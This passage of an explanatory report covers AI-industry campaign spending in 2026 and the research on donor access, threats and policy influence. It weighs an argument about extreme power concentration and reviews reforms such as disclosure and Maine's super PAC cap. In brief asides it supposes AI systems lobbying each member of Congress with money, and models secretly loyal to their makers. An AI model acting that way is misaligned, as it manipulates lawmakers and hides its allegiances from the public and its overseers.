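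*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports that 12.5% of congressional offices provided the member of Congress or the chief of staff when told that the people asking to meet were donors, compared with 2.4% of other offices. The two groups of offices were about equally likely to grant any meeting (48% and 43%), so donors mainly got to see more senior people. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large in senior meetings, but its true size is uncertain because those meetings came from only about eight offices in the first group and three in the second. The experiment also can't show whether the meetings changed policy, because only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study and donors did no better at winning them over.

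Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, tested how city governments in five states handled public-records requests and found no sign that donors had an advantage. The two results are compatible because officials have a legal duty to answer a records request, whereas a member of Congress chooses whom to meet and has limited time.

A legislator can also help a donor without changing a vote. *Buying Time* (Hall and Wayman, 1990) studied three House committees and found that money affected how actively members took part in committee work. A member who already agrees with AI developers might do nothing for them until a donation, or a lobbyist with a finished draft, makes an amendment worth the time. The study is weaker evidence than an experiment because donors may pick the members who would have worked hardest anyway. *How Do Interest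 Groups Seek Access to Committees?* (Fouirnaies and Hall, 2016) argues that interest groups also have reason to value access to the people who decide which legislators sit on a committee.

### Bills that nobody writes

Roll calls cover only the bills that come to a vote. Suppose ten legislators each plan a bill requiring audits of AI developers, and nine give up after seeing a colleague attacked. The tenth bill gets a vote, and everyone votes according to party and conviction. A researcher would find no connection between money and votes, even though fear of the money had stopped nine of the ten bills. Bills can also lose provisions before a vote. New York legislators passed the RAISE Act without the audits in its first version, and the reason for the change can't be determined from the roll call.

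Money may affect legislators even earlier, when they decide which problems to talk about. *The Power of Economic Interests and the Congressional Economic Policy Agenda* (Enns, Kelly and colleagues, 2016) argues that members of Congress who want support from organized interests have to signal this by discussing the problems those interests care about. A member could do so for years without casting a vote that looked influenced by money.

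Threats are harder still to study. Kalla and Broockman compare researchers who look only at money spent to police who decide that guns hardly matter in robberies because robbers seldom fire them. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) models such threats mathematically. In the model, an interest group threatens to spend money supporting a candidate's opponent unless she cooperates. If she gives in, the group doesn't have to spend it. This would help solve Tullock's puzzle, because the visible donations would be only a small part of the money that influences politicians.

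Chamon and Kaplan found some support for the model in House elections from 1984 to 1990, when special interests gave mostly to candidates who won easily. But groups that only wanted access to officeholders would also give to sure winners. AI super PACs have also spent heavily in safe seats, and either explanation could account for that spending.

No published study appears to test directly whether a super PAC's threats change what legislators do. In *The Effect of Fact-Checking on Elites*, Nyhan and Reifler (2015) sent randomly chosen state legislators letters warning them about the political risks of making false statements. Those legislators were later less likely to have their accuracy publicly questioned. Researchers could run a similar experiment on super PACs without threatening legislators with attack ads, which would be unethical. They could send a random group of legislators a news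 story about the campaign against Bores, then compare how many AI bills that group and the other legislators sponsor.

### Who gets the policy they want

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) covers four years of Washington lobbying on 98 issues. Policy did not change on most of them. The side with more money won only about half the time, partly because rich and poor groups often worked together. Defending existing policy was a bigger advantage than having more money, because a bill has to get past many points where opponents can stop it. An important limit of the study is that existing policy may already favor the groups that won earlier fights, so the richer side could have been influential long before the study began.

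In the fight over state AI laws, developers had the advantage of defending the status quo when they opposed SB 1047. Once states had passed frontier AI laws, that advantage shifted to opponents of preemption, because its supporters now needed to change the status quo.

The most famous study of unequal influence is *Testing Theories of American Politics*, by Gilens and Page (2014). They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. They estimated the separate influence of people with average incomes, people near the 90th percentile of income, and organized interest groups. They found that people with average incomes had almost no independent influence, while high earners and interest groups had a good deal.

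Critics pointed out that the rich and the middle class usually want the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the policy questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, argued that when two groups' views are this similar, it is hard to detect the influence of one of them with the statistical method Gilens and Page used. Gilens and Page can answer that people have little power if they get what they want only when richer people want it too. None of this is direct evidence about super PACs, because Gilens and Page measured incomes and the positions of interest groups, not donations.

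*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) is a better guide to when business wins. Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in several European countries and Japan. Managers tended to get the rules they wanted as long as the public ignored the subject, because politicians depended on the managers' expertise and few reporters were interested. When an issue is salient, meaning the public notices it and cares, politicians have more reason to side with voters. The evidence comes from a handful of countries, and an issue may become salient because business has already begun to lose. Still, the theory fits the 2025 moratorium, which collapsed once it had become a public fight.

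Salience alone may not give voters influence, though. Hall and Wayman found that committee members responded more to organized businesses in their districts than to unorganized voters, even on salient issues where the voters had strong preferences. Angry voters probably have more influence when someone organizes them, as local campaigns against data centers did.

### Research on AI companies and their ads

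In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 policy experts to identify how the industry might capture AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or shaping which problems officials worry about, and 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. These are opinions from a small group, so they are more useful for identifying possible channels of influence than for judging how much influence companies have. The interviews took place before the first AI super PAC existed, but they suggest that a study of election spending alone would miss much of how companies influence policy.

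Newer evidence comes mainly from ads and polls. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) describes a library of more than 175 ads funded with AI money in federal and state races, most of which do not discuss AI, according to the library's researchers. The organization behind the library is campaigning against the industry's spending, but Bellingcat had already noticed the same pattern in ads from both sides. Culpepper's work suggests a possible reason, which is that such ads can help elect a friendly legislator without making voters think about AI. Or other subjects may simply move more votes.

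Voters dislike AI money when pollsters tell them about it. In hypothetical match-ups in an April 2026 Politico poll, candidates did much worse if a group that wanted looser AI rules backed them, according to Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026), which reproduces Politico's article. Some of this may be a more general dislike of special interests. In the same poll, 41% thought that such groups had too much influence, and 12% thought they had too little. Guavy's *Industry Backed Groups Face Public Trust Crisis Amid Midterm Elections* gives the pollster's name as Public First, but this is not the super PAC network of that name. An October 2026 poll in key states found AI money even more toxic than money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic*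 (2026).

Respondents in these polls learn who is paying, but few voters have heard of the AI super PACs. An older experiment gives a better idea of how ads affect voters who don't know the group behind them. Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015), in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, showed people attack ads and found that those from unknown groups worked better than those from candidates. Telling people about a group's donors removed that advantage. Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment with ads funded by the AI industry, though it would be fairly cheap to run.

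Election results are also less clear than the polls. In Utah's Republican primary in June 2026, Representative Blake Moore beat a challenger who had attacked his position on a huge data center project, Axios reported. Moore had not directly opposed the project but wanted local communities to have a say over its water use. Voters may care about an issue and still accept a candidate who takes a moderate position on it.

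### Where money should work best

If this research is right, AI industry money is most likely to influence decisions that the public hardly notices. Suppose Congress requires audits of frontier developers and lets the Commerce Department decide what the auditors must check. Few voters would follow that decision, and officials would need technical help, which the developers would gladly provide. A lobbyist who got a meeting could bring a finished draft, and a slightly weaker test might save a company a lot of money without appearing in any campaign ad. By the same reasoning, money would have less influence on a public vote to ban state AI laws for ten years, because more voters would notice it.

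Campaign spending should affect the result most in a primary for a minor office, where voters do not know the candidates and nobody funds a reply. The California Assembly primary between Mark Pulido and Ada Briceño is fairly close to this case. The Bores race was also a primary, but his side had plenty of money to reply, and the fight made him well known. A Senate race in November is a poor place to spend unless it is already very close.

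An industry should also find it easier to block a bill than to pass one, and easier to do either if its companies agree. AI companies often disagree, and the political scientist David Primo told Good Morning America that the big companies "are not united". Legislators can therefore choose among experts as well as donors, and a company that claims an audit is impossible may have to explain why its competitor supports one. When OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all want the same thing, legislators may hear much less criticism of the industry's position.

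Predictions about threats are the most speculative, because when a threat works there are no attack ads, bill or vote for researchers to study. In theory, a threat should work best on a legislator who might face a difficult primary, cares only moderately about AI and could easily switch to another issue, such as housing.

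## Whether far larger sums could succeed, and what could restrain them

The donors of 2026 got little of what they wanted from Congress, but they also spent little compared with what they own. A much richer industry might spend enough to get its way, and then become too powerful to regulate. That argument has four steps:

1. The wealth of AI companies and their owners will grow far beyond what they now spend on politics.
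2. More money will buy them more influence over lawmakers.
3. They will agree to use that influence to keep limits off frontier developers.
4. Early freedom from limits will let them entrench their power, so later governments cannot undo it.

The argument holds only if all four steps do. Someone who thought each step was 70% likely, given the ones before it, would put the whole argument at about 24%. That is far too low to predict that the outcome will happen, but it is high for something that might be permanent.

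The fullest source for the later steps is *Extreme power concentration*, which Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, wrote for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Hadshar worries that a few people could use AI to seize institutions, grow rich enough to influence or bypass them, or make it harder for everyone else to understand what is happening. Election spending would be a fairly small part of this. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described one version in which elections continue and voters pick whoever offers them the nicest benefits, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

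### How much more the industry could spend

OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion and are preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Campaign Legal Center. An executive who owned 1% of either company would have about $10 billion, and less than 1% of that would cover the $79 million that all AI super PACs spent on federal races in the 2026 cycle. Going public would make that wealth much easier to spend, because owners could sell their shares.

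The largest technology companies could afford to spend even more. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists planned capital spending for 2026 of $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. The super PACs' $79 million is about one ten-thousandth of the total, which is roughly $740 billion.

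The table compares other sums with the same $740 billion. The figure for Elon Musk comes from *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* (Landymore, 2026), and the totals for congressional races come from Semblen.

| Political spending, 2026 cycle | Amount | Share of $740 billion |
|---|---|---|
| AI super PACs, federal races | $79 million | 0.01% |
| Musk's gifts to Republican campaigns, by late October | More than $445 million | 0.06% |
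| All outside spending on House and Senate races | $3.69 billion | 0.5% |
| Outside spending plus everything the candidates raised | $7.02 billion | 0.95% |

Four companies could therefore have matched all the money in that year's congressional elections with less than 1% of their capital budgets. But most of the $79 million came from a few individuals and from donors to nonprofits, not from those companies. Capital budgets are also not spare cash. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more in the third quarter than their operations brought in, and worries about this helped erase more than $1 trillion from the value of Nasdaq 100 companies on October 30.

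The best objection to the first step is that AI wealth may be partly a bubble, or that competition may pass most of the gains on to customers. Neither possibility weakens the argument much, because even if OpenAI lost 90% of its value, it would still be worth more than a thousand times what the super PACs spent.

### What larger sums would buy

The one-in-ten-thousand ratio shows that a lack of money is not holding these donors back. But because it compares two budgets and includes no data on votes, it is not evidence that spending more would work.

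Each extra vote costs more as spending grows, because later ads reach people who have already seen many earlier ones, and most of those people chose a party long ago. If the cost stayed at about $200 per extra vote, the estimate for Senate ads given earlier, 1% of the four companies' capital spending would buy 37 million votes, or about a third of the usual midterm turnout, which is implausible.

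In the 2026 elections, Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, gave Republicans more than five times what all the AI super PACs spent. Semblen also finds that the 25 largest individual donors to outside groups gave at least $1.03 billion, of which $849 million went to groups on the Republican side. Republicans still lost both chambers. They might have lost more seats without the money, and Musk was not trying to buy AI policy in particular, but the result counts against the idea that a few hundred million dollars more would settle an election.

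Fortune (2026) reports that the House candidate who spends more wins over 90% of the time, which seems to suggest the opposite. The same article cautions that lopsided races inflate the figure. Donors give to incumbents who are going to win, and nobody gives much to their opponents.

Larger sums would also give opponents more to attack. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which ads used messages about holding technology companies accountable, at an estimated cost of $60 million. It found only two ads from Democrats and their allies that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against these companies and counted many ads about data centers and prices, so the $60 million is not all a response to super PACs. Even so, the backlash was nearly as well funded as the AI super PACs. Landymore reports that in the three-state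 poll by Guardrails Action, an advocacy group linked to the Guardrails Alliance super PAC, a quarter of likely voters said they would switch parties to support a candidate who took a strong stance against AI companies and data centers. Far fewer would probably do it, but even a small number could decide a close race.

Threatening to spend against legislators may scale better than buying ads. A fund that could spend $10 million in each of the 474 House and Senate races of 2026 would need $4.74 billion, about 0.6% of the four companies' capital spending. In practice it would need much less, since a few well-publicized defeats might be enough. But legislators might not be frightened, because a fund that size would be a major story in American politics, and standing up to it might help them get elected.

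Larger sums are even more effective at buying access, mainly because voters rarely see it. According to Citation Needed's *Elections*, AI companies and executives gave $108,887 to House Speaker Mike Johnson and $104,300 to the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both in safe seats. Those sums are tiny for the donors, and the two recipients have the most control over what their parties do in the House. An industry with more money could also pay for more lobbyists, policy institutes and draft bills. Hadshar suggests that AI systems might eventually lobby each member of Congress individually, offering money and expert campaign help, but admits that nobody knows how well this would work. The second step of the argument is therefore weak if "influence" means winning elections, but much stronger if it means shaping decisions that few people follow.

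### Whether investors and executives would agree

Outside investors and lab executives both gain when a developer's value rises. They share an interest in plentiful electricity, cheap chips, low taxes and protection from lawsuits. Tech Oversight notes that House Republicans' 2025 budget gave the industry research tax breaks it had sought for years, and OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have little reason to disagree about those.

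Investors and executives disagree more about limits on frontier models. A venture capital firm owns parts of many companies, some of which build on models that anyone can download, and it usually has to return money to its backers within about ten years. An executive runs a single company and can't easily escape its lawsuits, reputation or employees, as Greg Brockman found when OpenAI's staff objected to his donations. Executives may also want rules that their rivals would find harder to meet, or may sincerely fear what they are building. An investor such as Ron Conway, with money in both OpenAI and Anthropic, gains nothing from a rule that helps one against the other but could lose from a rule that slows both.

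Investors who give political money most likely want a few years without any law that lowers the value of their shares before they sell. CNBC describes the donors as betting that they can influence bills Congress is already writing. Axios reports a more explicit plan by Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) backed by David Sacks, to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose. Publishing the scores would let the group show lawmakers what it wants without anyone having to make a private promise.

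One objection to the third step is that the owners already disagree. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), Molly White says the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". By the autumn, the leaders of several developers were asking for limits that investors had spent two years opposing. As the companies grow, employees will also own more of the money, and some of them have been funding the other side.

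But the argument can hold even if the industry doesn't fully agree. If half the industry's money is spent supporting strict rules and half opposing them, the opponents have the advantage, because a bill is easier to block than to pass. Companies that favor limits in principle can also block each bill because it would hurt them more than it would hurt a competitor.

### Whether early freedom would last

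Rich industries have lost political fights before. Standard Oil was among the most powerful companies in the country when the Supreme Court ordered its breakup in 1911. Hadshar would answer that oil companies needed workers, who paid taxes, voted and could strike. If AI replaces most human labor, governments might depend on a few AI companies for revenue, and a strike would cost those companies nothing. Hadshar illustrates this with a fictional developer, Apex AI, whose systems advise the government. When the president proposes blocking an Apex merger, economic models produced under the company's influence predict collapse, and the proposal "dies quietly".

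An early lead could also compound. If a developer's models can do AI research, they can help build better models, which do better research, and competitors may never catch up. A law passed five years later would then have to restrain a company far more capable than the regulator.

Hadshar gives several reasons why power might stay distributed anyway. Self-improvement may be weak, competitors may keep up, and voters, courts and the press will try hard to protect the power they have. Another weakness in the step is that the limits in dispute in 2025 and 2026 were mostly safety plans, audits and incident reports. None of these, including audits in Illinois, stops a developer from becoming rich or replacing half the workforce.

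The two subjects overlap. Hadshar recommends audits that check whether a model is secretly loyal to its maker, disclosure of what the most capable models can do, and protection for whistleblowers. A Congress that had rejected ordinary safety audits would probably not require these measures. Hadshar also warns that government oversight can make it easier for officials to seize power, so stricter limits would not remove the danger of concentrated power and might move some of it to Washington.

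This last step is the most speculative, and it depends more on how much labor AI replaces than on anything a super PAC does. It is also the reason to care about the other steps, because without it a bad law would be an ordinary political loss that a later Congress could repeal.

### Disclosure, coordination and enforcement

Faster and fuller disclosure has the best legal prospects of any reform, since the Supreme Court supported disclosure even as it lifted limits on independent spending. In *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, Issue One asks Congress to make political advertisers name their donors before Election Day. To work for AI money, the rule would have to require disclosure of the original donors behind gifts passed through nonprofits. It would also have to require disclosure of who made the ads when payments go through intermediaries, such as the companies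 that Leading the Future's super PACs pay.

Such a law would reveal who gave most of Public First's election money and who funds Build American AI. It would do less to discourage Andreessen and Horowitz, who gave $50 million under their own names. It would mainly help opponents and reporters tell voters who was paying before they vote.

The free-speech objection to disclosure rules is that donors to unpopular causes may face retaliation. In 1958 the Supreme Court barred Alabama from forcing the NAACP to hand over its membership list, and in 2021 it struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state the names of their major donors. An OpenAI employee who wants to fund a group opposed by the company's president has a fairly good reason to prefer anonymity. A rule that covered only large gifts for election ads would protect most people in that position and be easier to defend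 in court.

Stricter coordination rules are also lawful in principle. Ballard Spahr (2026), a law firm, explains that when the Court allowed parties in June to coordinate spending with their candidates, it left the ban on coordination in place for super PACs and 501(c)(4)s. Congress or the FEC could make campaign consultants wait longer before working for a super PAC, or stop candidates from posting instructions that super PACs can follow. Critics say vague rules make people afraid to talk to their own representatives. The effect on AI money would probably be small, since Leading the Future did not need Alex Bores's cooperation to attack him.

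Existing rules do little unless someone enforces them. The FEC needs four commissioners to open investigations or impose penalties, and at the start of December 2026 it had two, both Democrats. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that more than 300 cases were waiting, nearly a third of them close to the five-year statute of limitations. The Justice Department could still prosecute crimes (Garrett, 2025). *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the Senate was due to vote on two Republican nominees on December 7, in a group of more than 100 Trump appointments.

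A four-person commission with two members from each party can act only if all four agree. IVN's *No Referee in the Midterms?* predicts deadlock, because the commission was already splitting along party lines before it lost its quorum. AI cases might be an exception, since the industry's super PACs support both parties. The commission also has until about 2031 to act on Campaign Legal Center's recent complaint about the vendors. But a fine imposed five years after an election would not deter a donor with $10 billion.

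### Maine's cap on gifts to super PACs

Maine is the most direct test of whether a state can limit super PACs. In November 2024, 74.9% of its voters approved a law that, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine, bars anyone from giving a PAC more than $5,000 a year for independent spending on state or local races. Two Maine PACs sued, and the court ruled for them in July 2025. Miller (2026) reports in *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs* that the federal appeals court in Boston heard the case on July 29, 2026. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

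Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who signed the 2024 letter supporting SB 1047, is among the law's main defenders. In *If not now, when?*, Lessig (2026) accepts the Supreme Court's reasoning about independent spending but thinks the lower court that created super PACs misapplied it. Campaign finance law keeps a candidate apart from the super PAC but not from its donors. A billionaire can have dinner with a senator, mention an audit bill, and give $10 million to a super PAC backing the senator the next day. An explicit trade would be bribery, but such trades are hard to prove, which is why courts allow caps on direct gifts to candidates.

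This argument is clever because it does not ask the Supreme Court to overrule *Citizens United* or adopt a broader definition of corruption. Lessig says the Maine judge agreed that large gifts to super PACs can corrupt, but felt bound by precedent. Five other federal appeals courts had followed the decision Lessig attacks. If the Boston court sides with Maine, the case would probably go to the Supreme Court, which has just shown that it dislikes spending limits. Campaign Legal Center's *Dinner Table Action et al. v. Schneider et al* sets out the case for the law, which the group is helping to defend.

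The U.S. Chamber of Commerce raised the free-speech objection in a brief in *Dinner Table Action v. Schneider* (2026). The strongest version of the objection is that a cap would be unfair. Marc Andreessen could still spend $25 million on his own ads, which no law may cap, while 5,000 people who wanted to pool large contributions to answer him would face a limit. For AI money, a national cap like Maine's would mostly force very rich donors to advertise in their own names. That could matter because an ad from Meta is probably less persuasive than one from a group called Making Our Tomorrow. Maine's own law does not cover congressional races, though it would apply to state committees like Meta's.

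Maine voters also approved a ban on election spending by companies influenced by foreign governments. The ban might have affected AI companies with large foreign state investors. In July 2025, an appeals court upheld an order against enforcing it, according to the Maine Ethics Commission. A district judge has since permanently blocked important parts of it, according to *Free Speech For People’s Statement on the Federal District Court* (Erikson, 2026).

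### Public financing, pledges and an amendment

Governments may offer candidates public money as long as the candidates are free to refuse it. New York State, for example, matches small donations to candidates for its legislature, and Congress could do the same. Replacing everything that House and Senate candidates raised in 2026 would have cost $3.33 billion, which is affordable for the federal government but unpopular with people who do not want their taxes spent on politicians they dislike. Public money would not limit super PACs, but it would let a legislator answer an attack without looking for a rich ally. Public First says it exists to solve roughly the same problem.

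In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down the kind of public financing that would help most. Arizona had given publicly funded candidates extra money when opponents or outside groups outspent them, and the Court ruled that this penalized the other side's speech. A state can still give every candidate a fixed sum, such as $500,000, but it can't promise more to a candidate because they face $9 million in attack ads.

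Pledges raise no constitutional problem because they are voluntary. A company can promise not to fund election groups. OpenAI says it has not funded any, and Anthropic says its gifts to Public First Action do not fund them. Neither statement stops executives from giving their own money, so a useful pledge would have to include founders, senior staff and major investors. It would also have to cover both networks, since neither wants to stop while the other is spending.

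A candidate can refuse direct gifts from AI donors but not help from a super PAC, which by law must act independently. Scott Brown and Elizabeth Warren partly solved this problem in the 2012 Massachusetts Senate race. They agreed that if an outside group advertised for one of them, that candidate would pay half the cost of the ad to a charity of the other's choice. Most outside groups stayed off television. Such an agreement works only if both candidates expect to gain from it, and Bores, whose allies outspent his attackers, might have had reason to decline.

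A constitutional amendment is the only remedy that would bind future courts, and by far the least likely. It needs two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and then 38 states, so 13 states can block it. Campaign Legal Center wants to overturn the whole framework of unlimited spending, which the Supreme Court could also do by overruling its earlier decisions. The Court did abandon an earlier campaign-finance decision in June, but it did so to remove a limit. *First Amendment wins at Supreme Court to the horror of liberal justices* (Bolster and von Spakovsky, 2026) describes that ruling as simply common sense.

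An amendment would only permit limits. Members of Congress who had won under the old rules would then set them, and might choose limits low enough to protect themselves from challengers. They would also have to decide whether a company that owns a newspaper, a social network or a popular chatbot is spending money on politics when its product discusses an election. A strict cap of $5,000 on all donors would have stopped the $25 million gifts to Leading the Future, but also the $500,000 that Michael Cohen, the Berkeley researcher, gave to oppose it.
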